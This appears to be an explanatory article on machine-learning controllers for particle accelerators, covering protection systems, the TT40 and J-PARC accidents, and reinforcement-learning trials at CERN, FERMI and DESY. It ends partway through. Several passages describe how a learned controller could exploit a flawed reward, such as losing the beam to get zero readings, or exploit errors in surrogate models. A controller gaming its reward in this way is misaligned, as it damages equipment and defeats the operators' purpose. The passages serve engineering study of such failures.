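# Machine-learning control of particle accelerators: reliability, oversight and safety

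## How accelerators are run and protected

A particle accelerator uses electric fields to drive charged particles, such as electrons or protons, to high energy and magnets to steer them. Physicists collide the beams or fire them at targets, and chemists and biologists use the X-rays that fast electrons give off. A large accelerator has hundreds or thousands of adjustable devices. For most of the field's history, people have set these devices to values calculated from a physics model and then corrected them by hand. Machine-learning control gives some of that work to a *learned controller*, which is software that chooses settings by a rule fitted to data or found by trial rather than written by an engineer.

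*Accelerators on autopilot* (Kain, 2025) describes tailor-made machine-learning models as standard tools for optimising settings and spotting anomalies at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. How much a laboratory can safely leave to these models depends on how much energy the beam carries, how much of its behaviour the instruments can measure, and what equipment cuts it off when a setting is wrong.

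### From the ion source to the control room

J-PARC, a proton accelerator complex at Tokai in Japan, has all the usual parts, which Koseki and Hasegawa describe in *Present Status of J-PARC*. An ion source produces negatively charged hydrogen ions, which enter a linac, a straight row of accelerating cavities. Each cavity is a hollow metal chamber in which a radio-frequency electric field pushes the particles that arrive at the right moment. The linac brings the ions to 400 MeV (an electronvolt is the energy an electron gains in crossing a potential difference of one volt; MeV and GeV are a million and a billion electronvolts). A thin foil then strips off the electrons, and the bare protons circulate in two successive rings, called synchrotrons, which take them to 3 GeV and then 30 GeV.

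Magnets hold the beam on its path. Dipoles bend it, quadrupoles focus it as lenses focus light, sextupoles correct the focusing for particles of slightly different energy, and small steering magnets nudge it sideways. The larger J-PARC ring has a circumference of 1,567.5 metres. It contains 96 dipoles, 216 quadrupoles, 72 sextupoles and 186 steering magnets, but only five cavities, according to *Radioactive Material Leak at the Hadron Experimental Facility of J-PARC* (Koseki and Naito, 2014). Power supplies provide the magnets with current, and the current that a supply must hold is its *setpoint*.

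Operators can observe the beam only through instruments. Beam-position monitors measure its distance from the centre of the pipe, but only at separate points and often with a lot of noise. Current transformers measure how many particles are circulating, and profile monitors measure the width of the beam. Beam-loss monitors detect the radiation produced when particles leave the intended path and strike the machine, an event called *beam loss*. Operators have to infer what the beam is doing between the instruments. Accelerator physicists who work on learned controllers call this *partial observability*, meaning that the instruments do not measure everything that determines how the beam will respond.

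All of these readings and setpoints come together in the control room. Many laboratories connect them with a software package called EPICS, which gives each reading and setting a named *process variable* that programs can use to read or write it. The Advanced Light Source, an electron ring in Berkeley, California, that makes X-rays, has more than 230,000 process variables, according to Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues (2026) in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility*.

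Tuning means changing setpoints until the beam does what the users need, for instance until more of it reaches the target or less hits the pipe. It is needed even though a physics model should in principle give the right values at once. Kain explains that the beam's path responds to small variations in magnet strength, temperature, radio-frequency phase and even ground vibration, and that the errors typically add up along the machine. Iron magnets add to the difficulty because their field depends on earlier currents as well as the present one (hysteresis). Ground movement can also make a beam creep off course over a few days, according to the US Department of Energy's *The Future of Particle Accelerators May be Autonomous* (2019). This is an example of *drift*, the slow change in how a machine responds to the same settings.

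Laboratories have been automating parts of this work since the 1980s, so operators are largely left with the part where the model fails. They change something, watch the result and try again, which takes time. Operators of the Linac Coherent Light Source, an X-ray laser in California, logged their hours in 2015 and found that automatic tuning would free a few hundred hours a year. According to the US Department of Energy article, the work is hard for people because the machine is nonlinear, which makes the downstream effects of one change difficult to predict, and because there are many changes to choose from.

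### Control, machine protection and personnel protection

Three separate systems stand between a setting and its consequences. The *control system*, described above, sends setpoints to the devices and returns their readings. It may reject values outside a configured range, but it applies any setpoint within that range, even an unwise one.

The *machine protection system* sits beneath it and consists of fast, independent equipment that stops the beam when a monitored signal passes a limit. The signal can be a radiation reading from a loss monitor, a fault in a power supply, or the temperature of a target. At some machines the logic is reversed, and the beam may leave a ring only if every critical device has just confirmed that its current is correct.

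The *personnel protection system* is also separate. Its interlocks keep people away from radiation and shut the beam off if someone breaches the access controls. The law usually regulates this system most heavily.

A learned controller normally works through the control system, reading process variables and writing setpoints as an operator does at a console. The two protection systems work underneath it, regardless of who or what chose the settings. A bad choice by an optimiser should therefore end in a trip and some lost time, as an operator's would. This is why laboratories have been willing to experiment with learned controllers at all.

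Arithmetic shows why the protection has to sit there. Take a proton beam of 1.4 megawatts, somewhat above the 1 megawatt for which J-PARC's engineers designed its smaller ring, and suppose that the whole of it strikes one spot. Energy is power multiplied by time:

- in 20 microseconds, 1.4 × 10⁶ W × 20 × 10⁻⁶ s = 28 J;
- in one second, 1.4 × 10⁶ W × 1 s = 1.4 MJ.

Twenty-eight joules would heat a gram of steel by a little under 60 °C, and the larger amount would melt roughly a kilogram. Even an alert operator who presses a stop button half a second after the alarm lets 700 kilojoules through. An optimiser is also too slow, because it typically makes a change and waits for the instruments to settle before reading the result. It may also have produced the wrong setting itself, so it could not serve as the check on that setting even if it were faster. These figures assume a continuous beam.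 A pulsed beam of the same average power delivers its energy in bursts, so the figures are higher during a burst.

The four harms, from mildest to most serious, are lost beam time, activation, hardware damage and exposure of people to radiation. Lost beam time is by far the most common. Hellert and colleagues report that any interruption at the Advanced Light Source typically means at least 30 minutes of lost beam time, sometimes several hours, and stops dozens of experiments on more than 40 beamlines. Activation has lasting effects because lost particles make the surrounding metal radioactive, and the people who later repair that part of the machine receive a dose. Laboratories therefore set tight limits on beam losses. J-PARC's larger ring was delivering up to 240 kilowatts in 2013, and the collimators that catch its stray protons could absorb 2 kilowatts before an upgrade raised the figure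 to 3.5. Machine protection guards mainly against sudden damage, so a controller that kept losses slightly raised but always below the trip limit could activate a machine for weeks without setting anything off.

### A fault faster than its interlock: TT40, 2004

Two accidents show where the protection itself can fail. Neither involved any learned software.

On 25 October 2004, CERN staff were testing the extraction of intense beams from the Super Proton Synchrotron (SPS) into a transfer line called TT40. A septum magnet makes the last bend out of the ring, deflecting the departing beam but not the circulating one. Late that evening, the septum's power supply switched off just before an extraction, so the beam left at the wrong angle and hit the vacuum pipe inside a magnet downstream. The beam carried 3.4 × 10¹³ protons at 450 GeV (Goddard, Kain and colleagues, 2005, *TT40 Damage during 2004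 High Intensity SPS Extraction*), or about 2.4 megajoules. It made a cut about 25 centimetres long in the pipe and a groove about 110 centimetres long inside it, and drops of steel condensed on the opposite wall.

An interlock system was running at the time, but its check came too early to catch the fault. Goddard, in *Transfer Line Damage During High Intensity Proton Beam Extraction from the SPS*, reports that the supply tripped 13 milliseconds before extraction. Six milliseconds later, the surveillance software registered an error of 0.5 per cent, which was still within tolerance. According to a simulation, the current had fallen by 6 per cent by the moment of extraction. CERN staff knew about this gap between the check and extraction, which Wenninger (2004), in *TT40 incident at 23:46 on 25th October 2004*, calls a "dead zone", and a remedy was under development.

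The blind interval lasted about 10 milliseconds in a 28.8-second cycle, so a fault at a random moment would have about a 3 in 10,000 chance of falling within it. Wenninger gives this figure but rejects it because the trips did not occur at random times. The intense beam induced electrical signals in the cables of the septum's temperature sensors, and the magnet's controller registered the signals as overheating and cut the current. The faults therefore clustered around extraction, when the beam was most intense, and his more realistic estimate is between 1 and 10 per cent. The same caution applies to any calculation that multiplies small probabilities together, including one about a learned controller whose unusual settings might themselves cause the fault.

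Human decisions also contributed to the accident. The septum had tripped earlier in the test, and the magnet expert correctly concluded that the temperature alarms were false. He disabled them, through a software override according to Goddard, or by disconnecting the sensors according to Wenninger. He did not know that the same interference was reaching other interlock channels through neighbouring cables, and one of those channels most likely caused the trip that led to the accident. The team kept extracting beam while it investigated because delays earlier in the day had left it short of time. No single person was responsible for the tests and for safe operation. The two accounts disagree on how much time was lost. Wenninger reports about 24 hours of SPS downtime, plus some radiation dose to the repair crew, while Goddard reports several days of lost beam.

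CERN's main repair was to change the sequence so that a septum fault blocks the extraction first and the signal to stop the power supply goes out about 10 milliseconds later. CERN also moved the current check to 2 milliseconds before extraction. Goddard records a recommendation to make it impossible to bypass an interlock at dangerous intensities.

Goddard's simulation gave a peak temperature of 1,350 °C in a pipe that melts at 1,400 °C, yet the pipe had melted, a discrepancy the analysis left unresolved. Kain's *Damage Levels* points out that engineers generally set protection limits from simulated damage levels of this kind. CERN tested the practice by deliberately steering a 450 GeV beam onto metal samples. The safety of a controller that stays inside the limits depends on how accurate those estimates are.

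### What operators did after the alarm: J-PARC, 2013

In J-PARC's hadron hall, physicists study particles that protons knock out of a small gold target. The protons leave the larger ring over two seconds, while an automatic feedback loop adjusts two kinds of quadrupole magnet to keep the flow even. At about 11:55 on 23 May 2013, the power supply of one of these magnets did not respond to its commands for about 0.3 seconds, and then its current jumped to 159 amperes. About 2 × 10¹³ protons left the ring in 5 milliseconds. J-PARC Center's slides for a prefectural safety committee, *J-PARCハドロン実験施設における放射性物質漏えい事故について* (2013), give the energy as 96 kilojoules and the intensity as about 250 times normal. Part of the gold melted. Neither the target's container nor the concrete shielding around it was airtight, so radioactive material leaked into the hall, where people were working.

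Koseki and Hasegawa trace the fault to an ageing circuit board in a power supply that had run without failure since 2009. The machine protection system tripped, but too slowly to save the target. Koseki and Naito report that the shutdown took more than 6 milliseconds after a fault was detected, which was longer than the whole burst. J-PARC has since cut the shutdown time to below 1 millisecond and lowered the supply's maximum current from 340 to 120 amperes, so even a complete failure of the feedback loop would do less damage.

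Up to this point, the events resemble those at TT40. The best record of the next day and a half is a table of decisions in *大強度陽子加速器施設Ｊ-ＰＡＲＣハドロン実験施設における放射性物質の漏えいについて（第二報）* (2013), the second report to Japan's nuclear regulator from JAEA and KEK, the two research bodies that run the complex.

Eleven minutes after the trip, the operators began clearing the alarms. One of them, a tracking error in the power supply, had never occurred before, and the specialist on duty could not say why it had appeared. But it reset normally, and he judged the supply healthy. The accelerator's shift leader attributed the sudden loss of beam to a misfiring extraction magnet, a fault he saw every few months. The crew at the hadron hall checked the magnets and the vacuum, and the operators sent one test pulse, which arrived where it should. By 12:08 the beam was back in continuous operation.

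A few minutes later the hall's shift leader learned that the yield of secondary particles had dropped to about 40 per cent of normal. The target was damaged, but he assumed that the beam had shifted slightly and moved it sideways until the yield had almost recovered. The recovery seemed to confirm his assumption and removed the evidence of damage. An optimiser set to maximise yield would presumably have made the same adjustment sooner, without recording it in the logbook.

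Over the next hours, a safety magnet on one beamline would not switch on, counting rates in an experiment climbed, and by 13:30 radiation monitors in the hall read about ten times their usual level. The operators stopped the beam at 14:26. Staff suspected that the monitors might be faulty, so at 15:15 they ran the hall's exhaust fans to see whether the readings would fall. The readings fell because the fans were blowing the radioactive air outdoors. The crew concluded that a misdirected beam was making the air radioactive, and at 15:32 they asked for beam again to correct its path. The machine then ran for about another 40 minutes.

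An extraction specialist at KEK's main site in Tsukuba made the correct diagnosis. He had noticed the log entry about the trip and begun examining the data on his own. At 17:18 he told the person in charge of the hall's beam equipment that the target might be damaged. Staff still restarted the fans at 17:30, this time to lower the dose to people in the hall, and ran them for more than two days. An organised evacuation began only after the restart, although one employee had been urging colleagues to leave since about 14:00. At 21:10 the next day, some 33 hours after the burst, J-PARC called the emergency contact of the JAEA research institute on whose site it stands, and Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority learned of the accident at about 21:19. By then a neighbouring nuclear fuel laboratory had asked about a rise on its own monitors.

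Thirty-four workers received between 0.1 and 1.7 millisieverts, all below the legal limit. The estimated dose at the nearest site boundary was 0.17 microsieverts, revised down from 0.29. The harm to health was slight, but the hall did not reopen to users until 24 April 2015, 23 months later (J-PARC, 2015). The table of decisions lists no trip of the personnel protection system. Nobody had entered a forbidden area, but the radioactivity had spread to areas where people were allowed to be.

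The human operators' record here is mixed. They went wrong when an unfamiliar event looked like a familiar one and when they could not see the relevant reading. The crew's control room could not display the radiation monitors, according to J-PARC Center's *大強度陽子加速器施設Ｊ－ＰＡＲＣにおける放射性物質の漏えい事案等に対する取組について* (2013), a report to the science ministry. But a person also worked out what had happened, from data that had been available since noon, because he had the time and did not accept the first explanation. J-PARC's new rules are meant to allow for this kind of investigation. An ambiguous event now puts the facility in a state of "caution", in which the beam stops while the responsible manager collects the facts, and restarting requires the agreement of the radiation protection supervisor.

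### Three kinds of learned controller

*Reinforcement learning* trains a controller by rewarding the outcomes of its actions. The controller reads the instruments, changes some setpoints and receives a score. Over many trials, it adjusts its *policy*, the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. Early trials are often poor, so it matters whether they take place in a simulation or on a live beam.

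*Bayesian optimisation* searches for good settings by fitting a statistical model, commonly a Gaussian process, to the trials made so far and using it to choose the next one. It suits machines on which each trial uses beam time. Kain reports that in 2024 it readjusted 21 settings for injecting lead ions into one of CERN's rings after a change of stripping foil, in only a few dozen trials.

A *language-model agent* is a system in which a language model plans steps and calls tools, including tools that act on the machine. Hellert and colleagues built one at the Advanced Light Source that takes a request in plain English, finds the process variables it needs and writes a script to carry out the measurement. Such an agent can write a new procedure for every request and access any process variable its permissions allow, whereas the other two usually work on a short list of settings an engineer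 has chosen beforehand.

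## Learning by trial on a live beam: CERN and FERMI

Training a policy on the real machine uses beam time, and because the first trials are partly random, some of them send the beam where it should not go. CERN had a chance to measure both effects in 2019, when most of its accelerators were off for an upgrade but two smaller ones ran for part of the year. *Sample-efficient reinforcement learning for CERN accelerator control* (Kain, Hirlander and colleagues, 2020) reports the results of training steering policies from scratch on these two.

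### Half an hour of beam at AWAKE

In the AWAKE experiment at CERN, bunches of 400 GeV protons drive waves through a plasma, and the waves accelerate electrons. The learned controller steered only the electrons, which travel 12 metres to the plasma at an energy of 18 MeV.

At each step the policy received the horizontal readings of 11 beam-position monitors, expressed as distances from a reference path. It could adjust each of 11 steering magnets by at most 300 microradians. The reward was minus the root-mean-square (RMS) distance from the reference path, which is the square root of the average squared distance. This reward is never positive, so the policy gets the highest total over an episode by correcting the path in as few steps as possible.

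Each episode began with random magnet settings that pushed the beam up to 7 millimetres RMS off its path, two to three times as far as normal drift does. It ended when the RMS distance fell below 2 millimetres or after 50 steps. It also ended early if the beam hit the pipe or a setting went beyond a hardware or machine-protection limit.

When the beam hits the wall, the monitors further along read exactly zero, as they would for a perfectly centred beam. The reward calculated from these readings could therefore have encouraged the controller to lose the beam near the start of the line. To prevent this, Kain and colleagues replaced every exact zero with 17 millimetres, the distance from the centre to the wall.

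The number of trials depended heavily on the learning algorithm. The CERN team used normalised advantage functions (NAF), a form of Q-learning. Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The best action is the one with the highest Q, but finding it among all combinations of 11 continuous magnet changes would be a search in itself. NAF avoids the search by assuming that Q has a single peak of a known shape:

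Q(s, a) = V(s) − ½ (a − μ(s))ᵀ P(s) (a − μ(s))

A neural network outputs V, μ and P for each state. P is a positive-definite matrix, so the subtracted term is zero when a = μ(s) and positive otherwise. The best action is therefore μ(s), and its value is V(s). With a single magnet, the formula describes an upside-down parabola that peaks at μ.

At each step, an action a takes the beam from state s to state s′ and earns a reward r. The algorithm computes the target r + γV(s′), where γ = 0.999 gives later rewards almost the same weight as immediate ones, and adjusts the network to bring Q(s, a) closer to that target. It stores all the steps and reuses them many times, picking badly predicted ones more often. It explores by adding random noise to each action, with less noise in each successive episode. In a simulation of the AWAKE line, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular algorithm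 that discards old data, needed at least ten times as many trials.

The first successful training, on 22 November 2019, took about 350 steps and 30 minutes. This is about five seconds a step, consistent with each observation averaging five readings taken once a second. In the first episodes the controller often made the beam's path worse. After about 15 episodes, or 90 steps, it was correcting the path in one or two steps, mostly to an error below 1 millimetre.

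A numerical optimiser needed about 30 steps for the same correction and has to start again each time, so the training took about as much beam time as 12 optimiser runs. AWAKE's operators did not need either method, because they already had a conventional one that also takes one or two steps. It inverts a table of how far each magnet moves the beam at each monitor. A policy trained entirely in simulation did equally well on the real line.

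AWAKE was safe mainly because its electron beam was weak. Kain and colleagues chose the line partly because losing the beam there could do no significant damage, and *Hybrid actor-critic algorithm for quantum reinforcement learning at CERN beam lines* (2022) gives the same reason for using it again. The bad early episodes were therefore harmless, but they would matter most on a machine with a more powerful beam.

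### Tighter limits at Linac4

Linac4 is a better test of the risk. It accelerates negative hydrogen ions to 160 MeV for CERN's chain of proton machines, and its protection limits are much stricter. Machine learning was also potentially more useful there, because the control system has no working model of the beam and operators usually tune the accelerator by hand.

The policy read 17 monitors and adjusted 16 magnets, again only in the horizontal plane. The team had half a day, on 27 November 2019. It capped the RMS distance at 3 millimetres, compared with 12 at AWAKE, so it could not reuse the training parameters that had worked there. With no simulation available, it had to find new ones on the live machine. The team spent much of the half day stopping the controller from running straight into the protection limits as it explored.

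The successful training took about 300 steps. Linac4 delivers 0.83 pulses a second, so 300 pulses take only six minutes. Papers on this subject usually compare the number of training steps, but that number leaves out most of the time the experiment took.

After about 125 training steps, the policy could bring the beam within 1 millimetre in at most three steps. A numerical optimiser needed about 70, so the training would have saved more steps than it used after five corrections. Making up for the half day would take many more corrections. There was no time left to test whether the policy would still work a week later.

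Three safeguards limited the harm that training could do at Linac4. No magnet current could change by more than 0.5 amperes in a step. If the beam strayed beyond the cap, the training software ended the episode and restored safe settings. The machine protection system remained in place as a backstop.

The cap could miss a large deviation at a single monitor, because an RMS value is a kind of average. If 16 of the 17 monitors read zero, the last one can read 3 × √17, or about 12 millimetres, before the RMS reaches 3 millimetres. A beam that far out at one point may well be hitting something, and only the protection system would detect it.

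### Practising on learned models at FERMI

FERMI, in Trieste, is a free-electron laser, which produces intense light by sending an electron beam through rows of magnets. An ordinary laser beam, called the seed, has to overlap the electrons for the process to start properly. Two mirrors aim the seed, and four voltages set their angles. In *Model-free and Bayesian Ensembling Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Particle Accelerator Control*, Hirlaender and Bruchon (2020) trained policies to adjust these voltages until the light's intensity reached 95 per cent of the best an expert had found by hand. No voltage could change by more than a twelfth of its range in one step.

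They compared a model-free approach with a model-based one. The model-free approach was NAF, in a form close to the original algorithm and in an improved version. The model-based approach fitted neural networks to the real trials to predict the result of any mirror movement, then trained the policy on those predictions. These artificial trials use no beam time, but the policy may learn to exploit the networks' errors.

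Hirlaender and Bruchon dealt with this by fitting several networks to the same data, each starting from different random weights. The networks make similar predictions where there are many real trials but diverge where there are few, because each stays close to its initial predictions. A large difference between predictions is therefore a sign that the models lack data for that region. In one version of the method, the software picked a network at random for each artificial step, which made it hard for the policy to exploit the errors of any single network. Artificial episodes lasted at most ten steps because small prediction errors accumulate.

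The software alternated between running trials on the real machine and training the policy on the networks that modelled it. The version that needed the fewest real trials ran 25, refitted the networks, trained the policy for 10,000 simulated steps and then ran 25 more. The software also tested the policy on each network separately. Once the policy stopped improving on some of them, it was ready for a test on the real machine. With a single network instead of an ensemble, training had not succeeded after 500 real trials.

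The model-based methods needed 450 and 500 real trials, and the model-free ones 824 and 1,074. Once trained, the model-free policies were slightly better, reaching the target in an average of 2.6 steps, compared with 3.3 and 4.5 for the model-based ones. Santamaria Garcia, Xu and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Particle Accelerators* (2025), credit the model-based methods with the better final performance, but Hirlaender and Bruchon themselves conclude the opposite. The comparison is rough because the tests took place on different days and the model-based training stopped when the beam time ran out.

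Halving the number of trials may not have shortened the shift, because training on the artificial trials took much longer than collecting the real ones. Each model-based policy succeeded in all 50 of its test episodes. If those episodes were independent, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

The policy's only input was the four mirror voltages, so if the electron beam moved and the best voltages changed, the policy could not detect it. Hirlaender and Bruchon's remedy is to retrain the policy, which takes fairly little effort with their method. The physical risk was small because the mirrors steer the seed laser, not the electron beam, so a bad choice of voltages mostly meant less light. An expert was also at hand. Hirlaender and Bruchon thank Giulio Gaio for helping to set up the machine and restore it.

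### From hundreds of trials to dozens

All of these results are now at least six years old, and later researchers have tried to reduce the number of trials further. One reason is that the machine drifts, and a policy that stops working has to learn again. A steering policy that Kain and colleagues trained at AWAKE in June 2020 still worked in September without retraining. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (Anzalone, 2026) describes later work by Velotti and colleagues, whose policies set up the whole AWAKE electron line in a handful of steps, when numerical optimisers needed up to a few hundred. But weeks or months later the same policies took longer or failed, because the relation between settings and beam had changed. The steering policy probably lasted better because steering depends mostly on the layout of the magnets, which stayed the same.

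*Meta-reinforcement learning* prepares a policy for such changes. The training software creates many versions of the task, for example beam lines with slightly different magnet strengths. It briefly trains a copy of the policy on one version and scores the result. It then adjusts the policy's starting parameters so that such copies do better on average after their brief training. The aim is for the policy to adapt after only a few real trials, an approach called few-shot learning.

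According to Anzalone, a policy for the AWAKE line adapted in this way within three to six steps while hidden properties of the line drifted. Santamaria Garcia and colleagues specify that this was in simulation. Hirlaender, Lamminger and colleagues also used a physics simulation of the line in *Towards Few-Shot Reinforcement Learning in Particle Accelerator Control* (2024). Preparing a policy this way takes a lot of simulated data, and there is little reason to expect it to adapt quickly to a kind of drift that was missing from its training.

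The other route is *model predictive control*, which stores no policy. At every step, the controller uses a model to predict the results of its next several moves and finds the best sequence within the magnets' limits. It makes only the first move, measures the beam and plans again. Engineers have long done this with models they wrote themselves. In the newer work, the controller fits a Gaussian process, the statistical model used in Bayesian optimisation, to data from the trials as they arrive. Hirlaender, Lamminger and colleagues used Gaussian processes in *Ultra Fast Reinforcement Learning Demonstrated at CERN AWAKE* (2023) for an agent that learned to control the beam's trajectory at AWAKE.

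Hirlaender, Mironova and colleagues, in *Causal GP-MPC* (2026), reduced the data needed further by building in the fact that a magnet can affect only the monitors downstream of it. Their controller has one Gaussian process for each of ten monitors, and each process ignores everything further along the line. In simulation, it learned to steer the AWAKE beam from about 40 trials, whereas PPO needed about a million. At five seconds per step, as in the 2019 experiment, 40 trials would take a little over three minutes and a million 58 days.

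For the same simulations, the table gives the percentage of 50 random starts in which each controller kept the beam inside the pipe. Noise is the measurement error as a fraction of the distance from the pipe's centre to its wall.

| Controller | Noise 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional matrix inversion | 92 | 76 | 70 | 32 | 10 |
| Predictive control with the exact model | 92 | 74 | 54 | 20 | 2 |
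| PPO, about a million simulated trials | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 70 |
| Predictive control, learned model | 44 | 44 | 32 | 6 | 2 |
| The same, with the downstream rule | 72 | 78 | 74 | 54 | 12 |

The paper ranks its controller second for survival, which is true at every noise level except the lowest, where both conventional methods did better. Even under good conditions, the controller lost the beam in more than a fifth of the starts. The test was harsh, since some starts were already close to the wall. But the losses also show that limits on the magnets are a poor substitute for limits on the beam's position. The controller obeyed strict limits on every magnet throughout, but while it planned to bring the beam close to the target, nothing in its planning ruled out a path that touched the wall on the way.

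At GSI, a heavy-ion laboratory in Darmstadt, damage is a more practical concern. Its SIS18 ring fills over many turns, and the incoming beam passes close to a septum, the kind of magnet involved in the TT40 accident. Hirlaender, Appel and Madysa, in *Data-Driven Model Predictive Control for Automated Optimization of Injection into the SIS18* (2024), chose predictive control partly to protect the septum and partly because it takes fewer steps than a numerical optimiser. A follow-up, *Robust Real-Time Optimization of SIS18 Injection Using Gaussian Process MPC* (2026), added fluctuations in the beam's current and size, based on measurements at the machine. In the simulations, the Gaussian process filtered out their random part.

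### Limits on average cost

Anzalone finds that every existing deployment of reinforcement learning at accelerators handles safety in one of the ways already described, or by subtracting a penalty from the reward. None offers a formal guarantee of safety. Santamaria Garcia and colleagues add that limits on actions cannot provide such a guarantee, because an action's effects may be delayed, depend on other settings or go undetected by the instruments. They report that the preferred approach for high-power beams is still training in simulation, followed by cautious use on the machine.

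The standard theoretical proposal is the *constrained Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process is the mathematical description of a reinforcement-learning task: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that an action in one state leads to another, and a reward. The constrained version adds one or more costs, such as the amount of beam lost, and a limit on each. The policy must then earn as much reward as it can while satisfying

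E[Σₜ cₖ(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ dₖ

Here cₖ(sₜ, aₜ) is the cost of type k from the action taken at step t, and the sum runs over an episode. E is the expected value, the average over all episodes the policy might produce, and dₖ is the limit.

A limit on an average still allows rare but serious accidents. Suppose that an action that damages the machine counts as 1, every other action counts as 0, and the average total per episode may not exceed 0.01. A policy that damages the machine in one episode out of a hundred satisfies this constraint. Over 200 episodes, the length of the AWAKE training, the chance of at least one damaging action would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. Measuring lost energy instead has the same problem. Averaged over a thousand extractions, the 2.4 megajoules that cut open the pipe at TT40 come to 2.4 kilojoules each, the same average as if every extraction had lost 2.4 kilojoules.

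A limit of zero would in theory rule out the damaging action, since a cost that is never negative can average zero only if it is always zero. But the usual algorithm for these problems learns from violations. It multiplies the cost by a weight, subtracts the result from the reward, and raises the weight while the average cost is over the limit, so on a live machine the damage would occur before the weight increased in response.

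Other methods check each action before it reaches the machine. Action projection replaces a forbidden action with the nearest permitted one. Barrier functions are meant to keep the machine inside a safe region from one step to the next. Both methods depend on knowing which actions are safe, and for many machines that knowledge would have to come from a surrogate model, a fast learned approximation of the machine.

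Anzalone warns that an action the surrogate predicts to be safe may still break a limit on the real machine, because the surrogate has errors. Careful physics simulations have the same problem, as the analysis of the TT40 accident showed. Anzalone regards ensembles like the one at FERMI as a first step, since they can at least flag the regions where data are scarce. Ensembles help less with unmeasured variables. If all the training data come from days when the particle source was steady, the networks can agree closely and still be wrong on a day when the source is unsteady.

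## Tuning with an incomplete view of the beam: ARES at DESY

ARES is an electron linac at DESY, a research centre in Hamburg. Its operators often have to give the beam a chosen position and size before an experiment. The result depends partly on the beam arriving from upstream and on how far each magnet sits from its intended place, both of which are hard to measure there. Kaiser, Xu and colleagues (2024) used this task in *Reinforcement learning-trained optimisers and Bayesian optimisation for online particle accelerator tuning* to compare a policy trained only in simulation with Bayesian optimisation. They knew of no earlier comparison that used data from a real facility.

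### Five magnets and one screen

The beam passes through two quadrupoles, a vertical steering magnet, a third quadrupole and a horizontal steering magnet. It then hits a screen that glows where the electrons strike, and a camera photographs the glow. Software fits a bell-shaped curve to the image to measure the horizontal and vertical position of the beam's centre and its width in each direction. An operator chooses a target for each of these four numbers, and the controller adjusts the five magnets to reach the targets. The error is the average distance of the four numbers from their targets. The screen is accurate to about 20 micrometres.

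A bad setting at ARES does little harm. The bunches in these trials carried at most 29.9 picocoulombs at 154 MeV, or about 4.6 millijoules. The energy that cut open the pipe at TT40 was about 500 million times greater. No magnet could change by more than a tenth of its working range in one step, and the quadrupoles' working range was less than half of what the hardware allows.

### The partially observable decision process

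A *partially observable* Markov decision process extends the ordinary kind with a set of observations and a rule Ω(o | s), the probability of observation o when the machine is in state s. The policy receives o but never s, so in general its best action depends on everything it has observed and done so far. Kaiser (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning and Differentiable Simulations for Autonomous Tuning and Control*, sets out the ARES task in these terms:

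| Symbol | Meaning | At ARES |
|---|---|---|
| s | State | Magnet settings u, target beam b′, incoming beam I, misalignments M |
| a | Action | Changes Δu to the five settings |
| P(s′ given s, a) | Transition | Settings become u + Δu, while I and M ideally stay the same |
| o | Observation | Measured beam b, settings u, target b′ |
| Ω(o given s) | Observation rule | The physics that turns u, I and M into an image, plus noise |
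| r | Reward | Reduction in the error, on a logarithmic scale |

The state includes I and M, but the observation does not. Because of hysteresis, the real state also includes the magnets' earlier currents.

A simplified beam line shows why the missing variables matter. Suppose that the beam enters a single quadrupole at height x₀, travelling level, and reaches a screen one metre further on. The quadrupole bends the beam towards its own centre, which sits at height m. The beam's height on the screen is

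x = x₀ − q(x₀ − m)

where q is the quadrupole's strength, scaled so that q = 1 brings a level beam to the height of the magnet's centre. The controller starts with q = 0.5 and sees the beam at 0.5 millimetres. Two hidden states would produce this image:

- *A high beam:* x₀ = 1 mm and m = 0, so x = 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 mm.
- *A high magnet:* x₀ = 0 and m = 1 mm, so x = 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 mm.

The beam's width is the same in both cases because it does not depend on where the centre lies. Suppose the target is a narrower beam at height zero, and narrowing it requires q = 1. With the high beam, this change alone brings x to zero. With the high magnet, it moves the beam to 1 millimetre, so the controller also has to steer it down by one milliradian. A controller that acts on the image alone must make the same first move in both cases. If it compromises by steering down half a milliradian, it misses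 by half a millimetre either way.

A small trial move would distinguish the two cases. Raising q to 0.6 lowers the beam to 0.4 millimetres in the high-beam case but raises it to 0.6 millimetres in the high-magnet case. A controller that stores the earlier image can use the change to tell which case applies. A controller without memory can still succeed by correcting the remaining error after each new image, but this takes extra steps. The ARES policy works this second way because its input at each step is only the current observation.

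This is also why the policy chooses changes to the settings rather than the settings themselves. Kaiser found that policies that chose settings directly worked in simulation but not on the machine, where the same requested setting can have different effects at different times. A policy that chooses changes can keep adjusting until the image is right.

### Training on many versions of the machine

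Training took six million steps. Each step on the real machine takes 10 to 20 seconds, so training there would have needed about three years of continuous beam time. Kaiser instead trained each policy in about 14 hours using Cheetah, a simulation that trades some accuracy for speed.

The simulation needs values for the incoming beam and the misalignments, which nobody knows. Kaiser used *domain randomisation*, drawing the unknown quantities at random from a plausible range in each training episode so that the policy had to learn behaviour that works across the whole range. The beam's energy varied between 80 and 160 MeV, its offset by up to 1 millimetre in each direction and the misalignments by up to half a millimetre. These ranges were wider than those estimated at ARES. The operator's target also changed in every episode. With at most 50 steps per episode, training covered at least 120,000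 combinations.

The reward is based on the logarithm of the error, so halving the error gives a reward of ln 2 whether it starts at 2 millimetres or at 40 micrometres. Without the logarithm, the rewards shrink near the target and policies tend to stop too early. A move that increases the error is penalised twice as much as the opposite move would be rewarded, which is meant to discourage the policy from passing through bad settings on its way to good ones. The penalty doesn't rule out such detours. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.55, so doubling the error and then cutting it to a twentieth scores −2 ln 2 + 0.55 ln 20, or about +0.26, which is better than staying put. The reward also contains no term for beam loss, which would matter on a more powerful machine.

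The policy ran on the real accelerator without further training, a procedure called *zero-shot transfer*. The software that defines the task can send commands either to Cheetah or to the control system, so the policy's inputs and outputs keep the same form. Kaiser and colleagues report that many earlier attempts did very well in simulation but sometimes failed completely on the machine.

### The comparison with Bayesian optimisation

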